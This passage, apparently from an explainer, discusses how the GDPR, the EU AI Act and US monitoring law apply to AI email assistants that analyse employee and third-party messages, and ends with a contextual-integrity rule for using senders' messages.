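The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to email metadata because the metadata concerns identifiable people. Its principle of data minimization requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Sorting Dev's inbox may require a count of who writes to him, but probably not a ranking of influence across the company. The principle doesn't specify how many days of email or how many mailboxes an assistant may access, so each employer has to justify its own choice.

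The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its intended purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. This would probably include an assistant that ranks employees by influence to help choose whom to promote, but not one that drafts replies. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions at work, but the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would therefore probably not cover inferring from Ben's wording that he is afraid of Ana.

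The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. An employer has to check which date now applies to its system.

Employers in the United States have much more freedom. The federal law on intercepting and accessing electronic communications makes exceptions for the email provider and for cases where a user has consented, so a company that runs its own mail system can usually read its employees' messages. Some states, including New York, require employers to notify staff about electronic monitoring, but notice doesn't reduce what an assistant can infer. A multinational might need a union agreement to keep email logs in Milan but only a notice to employees in New York.

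### People who never agreed

Even if every employee accepted the assistant, a supplier who writes to Ben would have had no say. If Ben connected an app to his own mailbox without asking anyone, his colleagues would have had no say either. Messages from the supplier and the colleagues still help the assistant infer things about them.

Under the GDPR, this can be lawful without consent, because a company can rely on other grounds, such as its legitimate interests. But the law also protects the supplier as a person, and the company has to weigh the supplier's interests against its own.

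One practical rule for such cases, based on contextual integrity, is to use a message only in ways its sender would expect. The supplier expects Ben to read the message and perhaps show it to Carla's team, so the assistant could use it to draft Ben's answer without adding anything to a stored profile of the supplier. Ben would lose some convenience, since the assistant wouldn't remember next month that this supplier prefers to negotiate by phone.
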